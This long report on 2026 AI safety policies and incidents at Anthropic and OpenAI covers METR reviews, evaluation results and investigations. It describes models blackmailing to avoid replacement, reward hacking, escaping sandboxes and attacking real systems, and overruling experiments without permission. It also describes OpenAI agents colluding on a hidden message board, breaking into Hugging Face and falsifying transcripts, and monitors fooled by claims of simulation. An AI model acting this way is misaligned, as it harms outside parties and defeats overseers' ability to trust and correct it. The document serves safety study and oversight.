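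METR nevertheless agreed that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of this kind. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone, but since the model's release METR had run its own tests, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating research in an important field. Use of Opus 4.6 had supplied evidence that Anthropic lacked in February, as iterative deployment should, but too late to inform the decision to release the model.

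### New thresholds, and no promise to pause

When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it also dropped its commitment to pause on its own if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. In June it said it would slow down or pause only if rivals at or near the frontier verifiably did the same, because a halt by one company would only change who was in the lead.

This argument has some force, because if several companies are close together, one company's pause delays the most dangerous models only by the length of its lead. But any of those companies can use the argument, and by its logic none has to stop as long as one carries on. It also leaves out some good that a lone pause could do, such as giving the company time to fix its own safeguards or showing governments that it takes its own warnings seriously. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that in September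 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to slow down. That request is consistent with the new policy, but its success depends on other people.

Anthropic also redefined the threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), which Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote in a personal capacity, describes the version of the policy in force since July. According to Cotra, the threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if AI is plausibly the cause, rather than more computing power or some other input.

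This wording addresses METR's main objection, because a speed-up would count even if AI had replaced nobody. It is also easier to check than the old wording in principle, but the company still has to choose a measure of progress, decide which earlier period counts as normal, and work out how much of the change AI caused.

Anthropic describes the doubling as a possible early warning rather than a sign that the danger has arrived. In an explanation quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company says it worries most about a runaway process in which AI repeatedly speeds up AI research, raising effective compute by a factor of 1,000 to 10 billion within a year.

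The gap between the warning and that danger may be smaller than it sounds. On Anthropic's very rough 2024 estimate, effective compute was growing 35-fold a year. At twice that pace, two years of growth would fit into one, giving 35 × 35, or about 1,200-fold, which is at the bottom of the range that worries the company most. The gap would be wider if the starting rate were lower. Doubling the pace from 10-fold a year, for example, gives 100-fold. A pace that doubles once and then holds steady is also less alarming than one that keeps accelerating, even if both produce similar growth in the first year.

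Crossing the threshold no longer triggers a stop. Anthropic plans to have certain protections ready by the time the threshold is crossed, including far stronger security and central logs of all critical AI development, which AI systems would search for signs of trouble. It also plans to check its models' behaviour systematically and to have in-house testers who are better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its public bounty programme combined. Mowshowitz thinks the company is not close to having all these measures in place, and that they would not be enough anyway.

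Anthropic also changed the wording of its separate threshold for novel weapons, those that might kill far more people than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. The threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make such weapons, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. In the August report, Anthropic wrote that its models may provide significant uplift to relevant attackers but do not meet the new threshold. Under the old wording, saying that the models may provide significant uplift would have come close to admitting that they had crossed the threshold.

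There is a good case for the new wording, because almost any capable model "helps" to some degree and nobody can test for a word that vague. Mowshowitz considers scarce expertise a reasonable main concern but worries that Anthropic will ignore other routes to a weapon. He also objects to changing a threshold when a model is about to cross it. He expects companies to rewrite a rule when a model breaks it harmlessly, and to act on an obvious danger even when no rule requires it. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly made good release decisions so far. If he is right, outsiders trying to predict what Anthropic will do can now learn less from its thresholds than from its judgement at the time.

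Anthropic also relied on judgement in its handling of biology in Fable 5. In August it wrote that the model could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks, while announcing that its safeguards would block fewer harmless questions. Anthropic loosened the classifiers because it had deliberately made them too strict. Requests in areas such as virology and toxicology still go to the weaker Opus 5.

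### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic published its second risk report on 14 August 2026, covering the period up to 15 July. By then, Claude was writing a large majority of the code the company merged into its products. Anthropic judged that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, so its models had not crossed the new threshold.

Anthropic had also built CoBench to replace some of the saturated tests. It consists of problems that Anthropic's staff once had to solve, and measures how often a model finds the underlying cause. The company removed problems that Mythos Preview already solved reliably, to leave room for improvement. On the rest, Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and a newer, unreleased model scored 62.8%. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%. Setting this level in advance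 makes the test much more useful than a survey, although Anthropic chose both the problems and the level.

The private version of the report was less reassuring about the doubling. According to Brinsa, it gave Anthropic's central estimate as just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

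In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold, so it doubted part of Anthropic's conclusion. In May, METR had accepted Anthropic's conclusion and disputed only the evidence for it.

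On the same day, METR published its own estimate of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. METR staff had worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, interviewed about fifteen people and examined internal data. The published analysis mainly uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, comparing the rise in scores since October 2025 with the rise between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results.

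| METR's estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from the index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgement | About twice, but 1.3 or 3 times would be no surprise |

At 1.9 times the earlier rate, Anthropic made nearly as much progress in one year as it would previously have made in two. The lower figure of 1.4 has two possible explanations. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would make the rise since then look steeper than it was. Or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models, so the comparison understates its progress. Which figure is right matters because 1.4 would put the company well short of the threshold.

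The estimate also depends on whether it includes models that Anthropic uses only internally. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the estimate was about 1.7 before the latest internal models were included. Someone looking only at public models could still argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise not changed.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. If so, AI alone had raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, which is less than double. But the policy requires only that the doubling be plausibly attributable to AI, and Cotra concludes that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. She also reports that Anthropic told investors, in documents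 filed for its planned share sale, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

Cotra argues that a doubling of progress implies a much larger speed-up for researchers. If better algorithms and more computing power each used to contribute half of progress, and computing power keeps growing as before, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for total progress to double. Improving algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra's simple model treats labour and experiments as equally important, so tripling the rate of improvement through labour alone takes nine times as much labour. She allows for a range of four to nine times, then raises it to perhaps ten because researchers find the easiest improvements first. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about twelve times. These figures agree surprisingly well, but the model leaves a lot out and the staff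 figure is another self-report.

If the pace doubled, the warning time would also halve, but hiring a security team or testing a safeguard would take just as long. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though Anthropic researchers described early signs that it might soon.

### What METR could not publish

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress, details of what might slow research down, and forecasts. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk freely and disclose which kinds of evidence were missing.

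The explanation is believable, since a rival would find it very valuable to know which methods were working. But readers still have to trust METR's judgement on the part of the case that persuaded METR most. METR accepted no payment from Anthropic, though it used free access to the company's models. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. METR also acknowledged that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticised the redactions. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable.

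### How late the reviews came

METR has repeatedly reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, but most of the reviews came out after Anthropic had released a newer flagship than the ones they covered. The table measures time from the release of the newest flagship each review covered, and leaves out smaller models.

| METR's review | Newest flagship covered | Days after its release | Newer flagships by then |
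|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage, 28 October 2025 | Opus 4.1 | 84 | Sonnet 4.5 |
| Sabotage, 12 March 2026 | Opus 4.6 | 35 | None |
| Automated research, May 2026 | Opus 4.6 | 85–115 | Opus 4.7 and possibly Opus 4.8 |
| Misalignment, 20 October 2026 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 133 | At least Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 |
| Automated research, 5 November 2026 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 149 | At least Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 |

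Even the quickest review was not fully up to date. When METR (2026) assessed Opus 4.6 in March, Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview, a much stronger model, for more than two weeks. By the time METR reviewed the case on whether Opus 4.6 could automate research in May, Anthropic had published a separate *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Mythos Preview, and about 50 organisations had access to the model.

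Flagships come out about every 55 days, so a review that takes four or five months can help Anthropic correct its methods but is unlikely to affect the next release. Some of the delay comes before METR publishes anything. The August report was already 30 days behind the models when it appeared. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published in October, took another 67 days, even though it was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal report.

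The acceleration estimate was much more current because METR's staff gathered the evidence inside Anthropic as the work went on. They published it a week after they finished, and it covered models in use that October. This kind of access could let outsiders warn a company before its next release. But two weeks later, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the measurements are getting harder to make. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated.

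## Blackmail, test cheating and sandbox breaches in Claude

Anthropic's danger thresholds depend mainly on what a model can do, but the company also tests how its models tend to behave. Three kinds of misbehaviour by Claude models have become much rarer in those tests since 2025: blackmailing people in invented scenarios, cheating on programming tasks, and using files and passwords from outside their sandboxes, the isolated computing environments meant to contain them.

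Anthropic changed its training to reduce blackmail, test cheating and sandbox breaches. It is harder to tell whether the changes worked, because a better test score could mean that training removed the tendency, that the model learned to behave well only in scenarios like those in the test, or that it recognised the test and behaved well for that reason.

A scenario unlike anything in training will expose a model that has only learned to pass the test. It is harder to tell whether a model behaves well only because it recognises that it is being tested, since it may recognise the new scenario as a test too. Models sometimes write in their reasoning that they suspect a test, but they can suspect one without writing it down, so researchers also use interpretability methods, which examine activity inside the network. Behaviour in real use is the best evidence, but only if the developer monitors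 it, and a rare fault may take millions of conversations to appear.

### Blackmail at an invented company

In 2025 Anthropic simulated a company and gave Claude Opus 4 access to its email. The emails revealed that an employee was about to replace the model, and that he was having an affair. Opus 4 often threatened to expose the affair unless he dropped the plan. Anthropic then tested 16 models and found that models from every developer sometimes resorted to blackmail, leaks or similar behaviour when they had no other way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals. In the main comparison, Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash chose blackmail 96% of the time, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta did so 80% of the time. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other options, so these figures don't estimate how often a model would use blackmail in ordinary work.

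Anthropic noticed the problem while it was still training the Claude 4 models, but did not yet know the cause. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered whether the company had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, and concluded that the main cause was a gap in its safety training. Nearly all of that training consisted of conversations with a user, whereas in the blackmail test the model acted through tools such as email. In this unfamiliar situation, it seems to have reverted to behaving like the AIs in stories from its pre-training data. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in a related test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

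The researchers then gave Sonnet 4 several kinds of extra training. They measured how often it misbehaved on average across three tests, in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Examples of good behaviour in scenarios like the tests | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with answers that reason about ethics | About 3% |
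| The same, with about three times as much data | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | About 1% |

The ethical advice result is the best evidence that training can remove the tendency. In those examples a person faces the dilemma and Claude only gives advice, so the model could not simply have learned the right responses to the tests. This method also needed about 1/28 as much data as the larger set of similar scenarios. Sonnet 4 also could not have recognised the blackmail test from published accounts, because Anthropic had finished pre-training it before the study came out.

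Anthropic trained Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 on scenarios like those in the tests. From Opus 4.5 onwards, it used broader training, including documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's account of the character and values it wants Claude to have) and stories about AIs that behave well. Models from both groups score at or near zero for blackmail. But in situations unlike those it was trained on, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5, so its low blackmail score was partly a result of training on scenarios like the test.

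Anthropic used the lesson from Opus 4 to change its training, but the changes did not hold up well outside the test until Opus 4.5, released 186 days later. Of the two flagships released in between, Opus 4.1 had neither treatment and Sonnet 4.5 had only the narrow one.

Recognizing the test could also explain some of the later scores. When asked in the 2025 study to consider whether it was in a test, Opus 4 chose blackmail in 55% of the runs where it decided the situation was real and 6.5% of those where it decided it was a test. The blackmail test is also now so well known that newer models' pre-training data probably includes descriptions of it.

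This makes new scenarios more informative. In one from Lynch, Hughes and colleagues' *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, a model working on a fictional AI research project finds that it has objected to an experiment on ethical grounds and that the project's leader has overruled it. None of the five Claude models tested, from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.8, secretly sabotaged the experiment in 20 runs each. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 11 of its 20 runs.

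However, the Claude models often blocked or altered the experiment without permission and then told the team. Opus 4.6 did this in 13 of its 20 runs, Opus 4.7 in 2 and Opus 4.8 in 5. No Claude model wrote that it suspected a test in more than 2 runs. Even with no sabotage in a hundred runs, the true rate could be as high as about 3%, and the researchers warn that a low rate may only mean they had not found the version of the scenario that would trigger sabotage in a particular model. Still, the results suggest that the improvement in honesty extends beyond the blackmail test, although the models' willingness to overrule people seems to have lasted longer.

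### Cheating on programming tests

Soon after Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, users and testers found that it sometimes wrote code that passed tests without solving the task. For example, a model asked to write a program that calculates delivery charges might just store the correct charges for the few orders that the tests check. Researchers call this reward hacking, because the model earns its reward without doing the work. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company did not detect this tendency until late in training.

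When it launched Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 that May, Anthropic said both were 65% less likely than Claude 3.7 Sonnet to take shortcuts on tasks where models are especially prone to them. Since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic has been building tools to spot cheating during training. These began as a handful of classifiers and grew into an automated review of every training environment, meaning the tasks a model practises on and the system that scores them. This directly links a fault in one model to the training of later ones, although the 65% figure does not show how much the new tools contributed.

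A year later, some Claude models still cheated often on a different kind of task, operating a computer through its screen. *Section 4a*, an online summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, reports that even when told not to cheat, Opus 4.6 did so 31.6% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 20.6%, compared with 3.8% for Mythos Preview. These rates can't be compared with the earlier ones for programming, but they show that the improvement after Claude 3.7 Sonnet had not eliminated cheating.

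In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It was also adding excessive disclaimers to score well on a reward meant to encourage honesty. In both cases the model was learning to satisfy a scoring system instead of acquiring the quality Anthropic wanted. Anthropic found these habits early enough to address them in the same model. It went back to a version from before they appeared and changed the training environments that had taught them.

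By spring, Anthropic was creating training environments faster than its staff could check them. It also found that some training runs had accidentally rewarded or penalised models for their written reasoning. Developers try to avoid this because it can teach a model to hide misbehaviour from monitors that read its reasoning. In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt the system. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults, including opportunities to cheat, and put them back only after fixing them. Even with the new checks, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

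Anthropic also tested what might happen without such checks. It trained an Opus-sized model on 80 real environments in which models had cheated or could have. In simulations, the model then broke out of its sandbox, attacked other organisations' systems, tampered with its own rewards and, to please a grader, gave advice on making biological weapons. Neither the same model before this training nor several released Claude models misbehaved to the same degree in the hacking simulations.

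This controlled comparison is strong evidence that opportunities to cheat in training can cause much more serious misbehaviour elsewhere. It doesn't show how much of the improvement in released models came from repairing training environments, because Anthropic deliberately made the faulty ones a much larger share of training than they would normally be.

### Sandbox breaches

Anthropic tests for sandbox breaches by giving a model a routine task in a weakened sandbox, with something useful, such as a password, just outside it. The instructions don't give the model permission to leave. *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) reports results from two such tests. One measures how often a model used material from outside the sandbox. The other, Siren, separately counts misuse, meaning use that no reasonable reading of the task would allow.

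| Model | Used outside material (over 1,800 scenarios) | Misused it in Siren (over 1,700 scenarios) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% | 25.8% |
| Mythos 5.1 | | 12.7% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 0.6–1.6% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 0.6–1.6% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | 0.6–1.6% |

The newest models still reached outside in 21% to 32% of Siren's scenarios, but they rarely misused what they found. A lack of ability is a poor explanation for the fall in misuse between Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, quotes a Mozilla engineer who said that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's results in finding software flaws.

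Anthropic had added training meant to stop models from breaking rules while working on their own. Oscar O'Rahilly, who helped develop Siren, said this training "could be a driving factor" in the improvement, according to a WIRED report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Created a Honeypot To Lure AI Agents Into Misbehaving* (2026). He also suggested that smarter models may reason better about whether to give in to temptation. This explanation is more tentative than Anthropic's for blackmail, where it tried different kinds of training on the same model. If the added training used scenarios like Siren's, the newer models may also have partly learned the test, as Sonnet 4.5 had done with blackmail.

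Behaviour in these scenarios also depends heavily on the wording of the instructions. In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026), naming the sandbox and stating six plain rules about its limits made every model 68% to 96% less likely to reach outside it. In five of the six models, removing text that gave the model broad authority or told it to search thoroughly cut the rate by 23 to 26 percentage points. All the models faced the same scenarios, so the fall from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2 is a fair comparison. But the paper describes the scenarios as deliberately tempting, so the rates are a poor guide to how often breaches happen in ordinary work.

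Some evidence counts against recognition as the main explanation. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports figures from Anthropic's interpretability work on a general audit of its models. In that audit, 35% of transcripts for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2 showed signs that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped one of its choices. Opus 5.5 was thus about as aware of tests as Mythos 5.1, but it misused outside material far less often in Siren. A one-point difference in awareness can hardly explain that, unless awareness in Siren differs greatly from awareness in the audit.

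It is also unclear whether recognising a test makes Claude behave better. Opus 4 behaved less responsibly in the blackmail test when it believed the scenario was real, but O'Rahilly said other experiments suggest that Claude behaves more responsibly when it believes this. cheema objects that Anthropic measured how often Mythos 5.2 recognised tests but gave little or no estimate of how this changed its behaviour.

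### When the systems were real

In 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during hacking exercises built by an outside partner. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open. In the worst case, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and then used login details from one of them to reach a security company's database.

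The UK AI Security Institute found similar behaviour when it gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise and deliberately allowed it internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes one of those nine runs, in which the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

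Anthropic had some warning of this. It had already reported reckless behaviour in Mythos Preview, but its checks before releasing Mythos 5 revealed nothing so severe. The first of the four incidents, in January 2026, involved an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic found it no sooner than August, after releasing Opus 4.6 and four more flagships. The company had reviewed only samples of the transcripts from most evaluations, and began a proper search in July after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a sandbox. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts then found no other incident as serious, which is a reassuring sign that such behaviour is rare.

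During the incidents, Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, and Anthropic at first took this largely at face value. Anthropic later reran the model from points midway through the attack, with stronger evidence that the systems were real. Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater risk of harm but mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Interpretability work weakly suggested that its statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model has written that nothing is real.

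Anthropic then simulated one of these exercises. In the simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Opus 5 came out six days before Anthropic disclosed the first incidents, so its improvement was probably not a response to them. The repairs to training environments that spring are a more plausible cause. Anthropic had also left cybersecurity tasks out of Opus 5's training, which may have made it less likely to attack.

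XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and the UK institute disagree about whether newer models improved because of better training or because they recognised the tests. Anthropic has some evidence for training. It measured its lowest rates of biased reasoning (interpreting evidence to justify carrying on) in Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5, on a new test kept out of training. In a separate experiment, adding more safety training lowered the rate on the same test. But in the simulated attack, the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly writing that the environment was simulated. Their 30% rate could therefore overstate how often they would take such actions on real systems, but it could be a fair estimate if they would mistake a real system for a simulation as readily as Mythos 5 did.

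There is less evidence from real use. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, it disclosed that an outside partner had seen the model exploit a sandbox flaw to read files it was not supposed to access. The company rated the incident minor, but it happened after the improvement from Mythos 5 and before the much larger fall in Siren's misuse rate.

Anthropic's response to the incidents went beyond training. It paused outside hacking evaluations, paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, and added monitors that can block a breach as it happens. Those monitors reliably caught the behaviour in the incidents. But a different monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 attack because it accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation. Anthropic now also tests new models on a misconfigured hacking exercise with no legitimate solution. That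 test will remain useful for checking later models only if the company keeps similar exercises out of their training.

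## OpenAI from the Hugging Face break-in to GPT-6.2

The OpenAI disclosure that led Anthropic to search its own transcripts in July 2026 was about an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. AI agents, which are copies of a model working on their own with tools, had escaped from an OpenAI hacking evaluation and broken into Hugging Face's servers. Over the next four months, OpenAI paused some of its training, released GPT-6 Astra with new restrictions, cancelled that model's planned successor and released a different one. OpenAI published enough for outsiders to trace, more closely than in any other case, how its findings led to its decisions.

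### Preparing for "High" risk

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds for hacking. A model is "High" if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

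Coulton's *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk* (2025) reported that OpenAI said in December 2025 it would plan as though each new model could be High. OpenAI was training models to respond safely to harmful requests and setting up an advisory council of security practitioners. Eight weeks later it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High. Like Anthropic with Opus 4, OpenAI had safeguards ready before it was sure it needed them.

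OpenAI strengthened those safeguards with each later launch, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). The safeguards were mainly meant to stop customers from misusing a released model, and OpenAI did not apply all of them to its internal tests.

### How the agents got out

In May and June 2026 OpenAI was training several research models that it did not intend to release. Many of the training tasks required agents to work alone and offline, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that on 12 May one agent left a note for others in a shared software service, and on 26 May another reached the internet through the same service.

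An internal team noticed both kinds of activity in late May. In early July the agents used the service so heavily that it crashed, so the security team rebuilt it and blocked one of the agents' routes to greater access. The rebuild also unintentionally erased the notes. The leaders handling the outage did not know about the improvised message board or understand what it meant, and OpenAI resumed its hacking evaluations.

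On 8 July OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a collection of hacking problems. Some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and others on one of the research models, which was similar in size. By that evening the agents had a new message board, and by 11 July they were running their own code at Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one. The research model's agents did most of the damage, but Sol's agents also took part and copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset. OpenAI had released Sol to everyone on 9 July, the day after these evaluations began. Before that, Sol had been in a limited preview.

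Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. The next day, according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's own data was affected. An alert about unusual account activity finally prompted an investigation on 19 July. By then, agents were also taking over one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its agents on 20 July and admitted it publicly on 21 July. Its essay on long-running models, in which the company praised what it had learned from careful internal use, is also dated 20 July.

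More than seven weeks passed between the first sighting and the alert, nearly as long as the usual gap between OpenAI's flagship releases. The company had over six weeks' warning before the break-in. Faster testing would not have helped, because somebody had already seen the behaviour and the news had not reached the people who could have stopped the evaluations.

### What the outside investigators found

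OpenAI let three outsiders investigate: two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. They spent a total of six days at the company. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those agents had joined the attack (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

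Many of these agents were given impossible problems. OpenAI later calculated that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 problems, and these 198 made up 93% of the problems discussed on the board. The agents soon worked out how to generate the right answers without doing the hacking, but they assumed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check transcripts for cheating, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

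The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at its peak quickly joined the attack. Some refused, and a few tried to prevent the transfer of private data. Others ran experiments that might help the group, at the risk of failing their own tasks.

At least a fifth of the agents whose transcripts the investigators studied showed a clear interest in tampering with those transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts contained false entries, all on a small scale. This is a serious problem for a company trying to learn from one model before building the next, because transcripts are much of its evidence about how a model behaves.

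Wijk and colleagues took no payment from OpenAI. The company could remove non-public information from their report, but they said it had removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted in the text. They mainly studied the week from 7 to 13 July and did not investigate the earlier escapes during training or how OpenAI handled them. Most of the evidence on whether OpenAI should have acted sooner comes from the company itself.

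OpenAI looked back at the training and found that, in one run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly probed systems they should have left alone. The training reinforced this behaviour. Unauthorised messages between agents also became more common during the run. OpenAI thinks the messages began as a side effect of training other agents to work in teams. If so, a habit learned in one setting spread to another, as with the goblins, but with much worse results.

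OpenAI also had AI monitors that could have caught the agents. It was already using them to read the reasoning of models in many of its largest training runs, but had not turned them on for these evaluations. OpenAI found that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This result probably makes the monitors look slightly better than they are, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring with the incident in mind.

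### The pause and Astra's "Critical" rating

OpenAI first responded by stopping frontier models in its research clusters from doing any work that involved running code or using tools with internet access. It then decided job by job what could resume. For two weeks it paused reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release, and it kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused any of its development over safety.

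Under the new rules, any system that runs code written by a model needs stronger isolation, and a single breach should not give access to the internet or other internal networks. Monitors must cover all training and evaluation in which models at least as capable as Sol can use tools. If a top-priority alert goes off, staff should stop the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it covers. That is a large share, so the monitoring is probably not just for show.

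Meanwhile, OpenAI was testing Astra, a model that had played no part in the break-in. On the evening of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, as it explained the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused any work on Astra that did not yet meet the stricter security rules. Axios reported that OpenAI also told the White House it would delay the model.

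By 1 September OpenAI had decided that Astra was Critical. Its experts had asked the model to attack a widely used web browser and supervised it without offering ideas. Astra succeeded after 29 hours, but against a version that turned out to lack some of the usual protections. It needed another 12 hours to defeat the official release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a more mixed result from the security company Irregular. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 realistic challenges, compared with 34 for Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. To its credit, OpenAI did not use that result to argue for the lower rating.

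OpenAI has explained the pause in different ways. On 18 August it said it was slowing down because of both the break-in and the early evidence about Astra. The same day, it told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Two weeks later it wrote that it had paused training after the incident to make its training systems more secure.

Most plausibly, the break-in started the response and the Astra result extended it. OpenAI's framework already required a pause at the Critical level, so the company would probably have slowed work on Astra even without the break-in. But the monitoring rule also covers models like Sol, which OpenAI rated only High. The break-in can explain that wider coverage, but Astra's test results can't.

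On 28 August OpenAI restarted the large training run for future versions of Astra. It released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 56 days after GPT-5.6, which is the median gap between its flagship releases since GPT-5. The pause therefore did not make customers wait longer than usual, though Astra might otherwise have come out sooner. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called the model a "generational leap" in Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). If he was right, OpenAI made a larger advance than usual without taking longer to release it.

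OpenAI initially limited the model's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers, and planned to give vetted defenders access through a programme called Daybreak Blue. In one of OpenAI's tests, which requested code demonstrating a security flaw, Astra completed 2.4% of requests under the default settings and 92% with Daybreak Blue access. The default model also refused 91.5% of a set of disguised hacking requests, compared with 59% for Sol. These restrictions follow directly from the Critical rating, which makes this one of the clearest cases of a planned test changing how a company released a model.

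### A test built from the break-in

OpenAI also used the incident to write a new test. It took the hardest ExploitGym problems and put a second copy of each answer in a nearby system that the model had no permission to attack. Sol tried to attack that system in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. In a slightly updated version of the test later that month, Sol tried in 59.6% of runs and Astra still never did.

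| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked the forbidden system | 56% | 0% |
| Followed improper instructions on a planted message board | 52% | 0% |
| Tried to get round a warning during office work | 64% | 19% |
| Caused an unwanted outcome in office work, with standard instructions | 8.0% | 3.0% |

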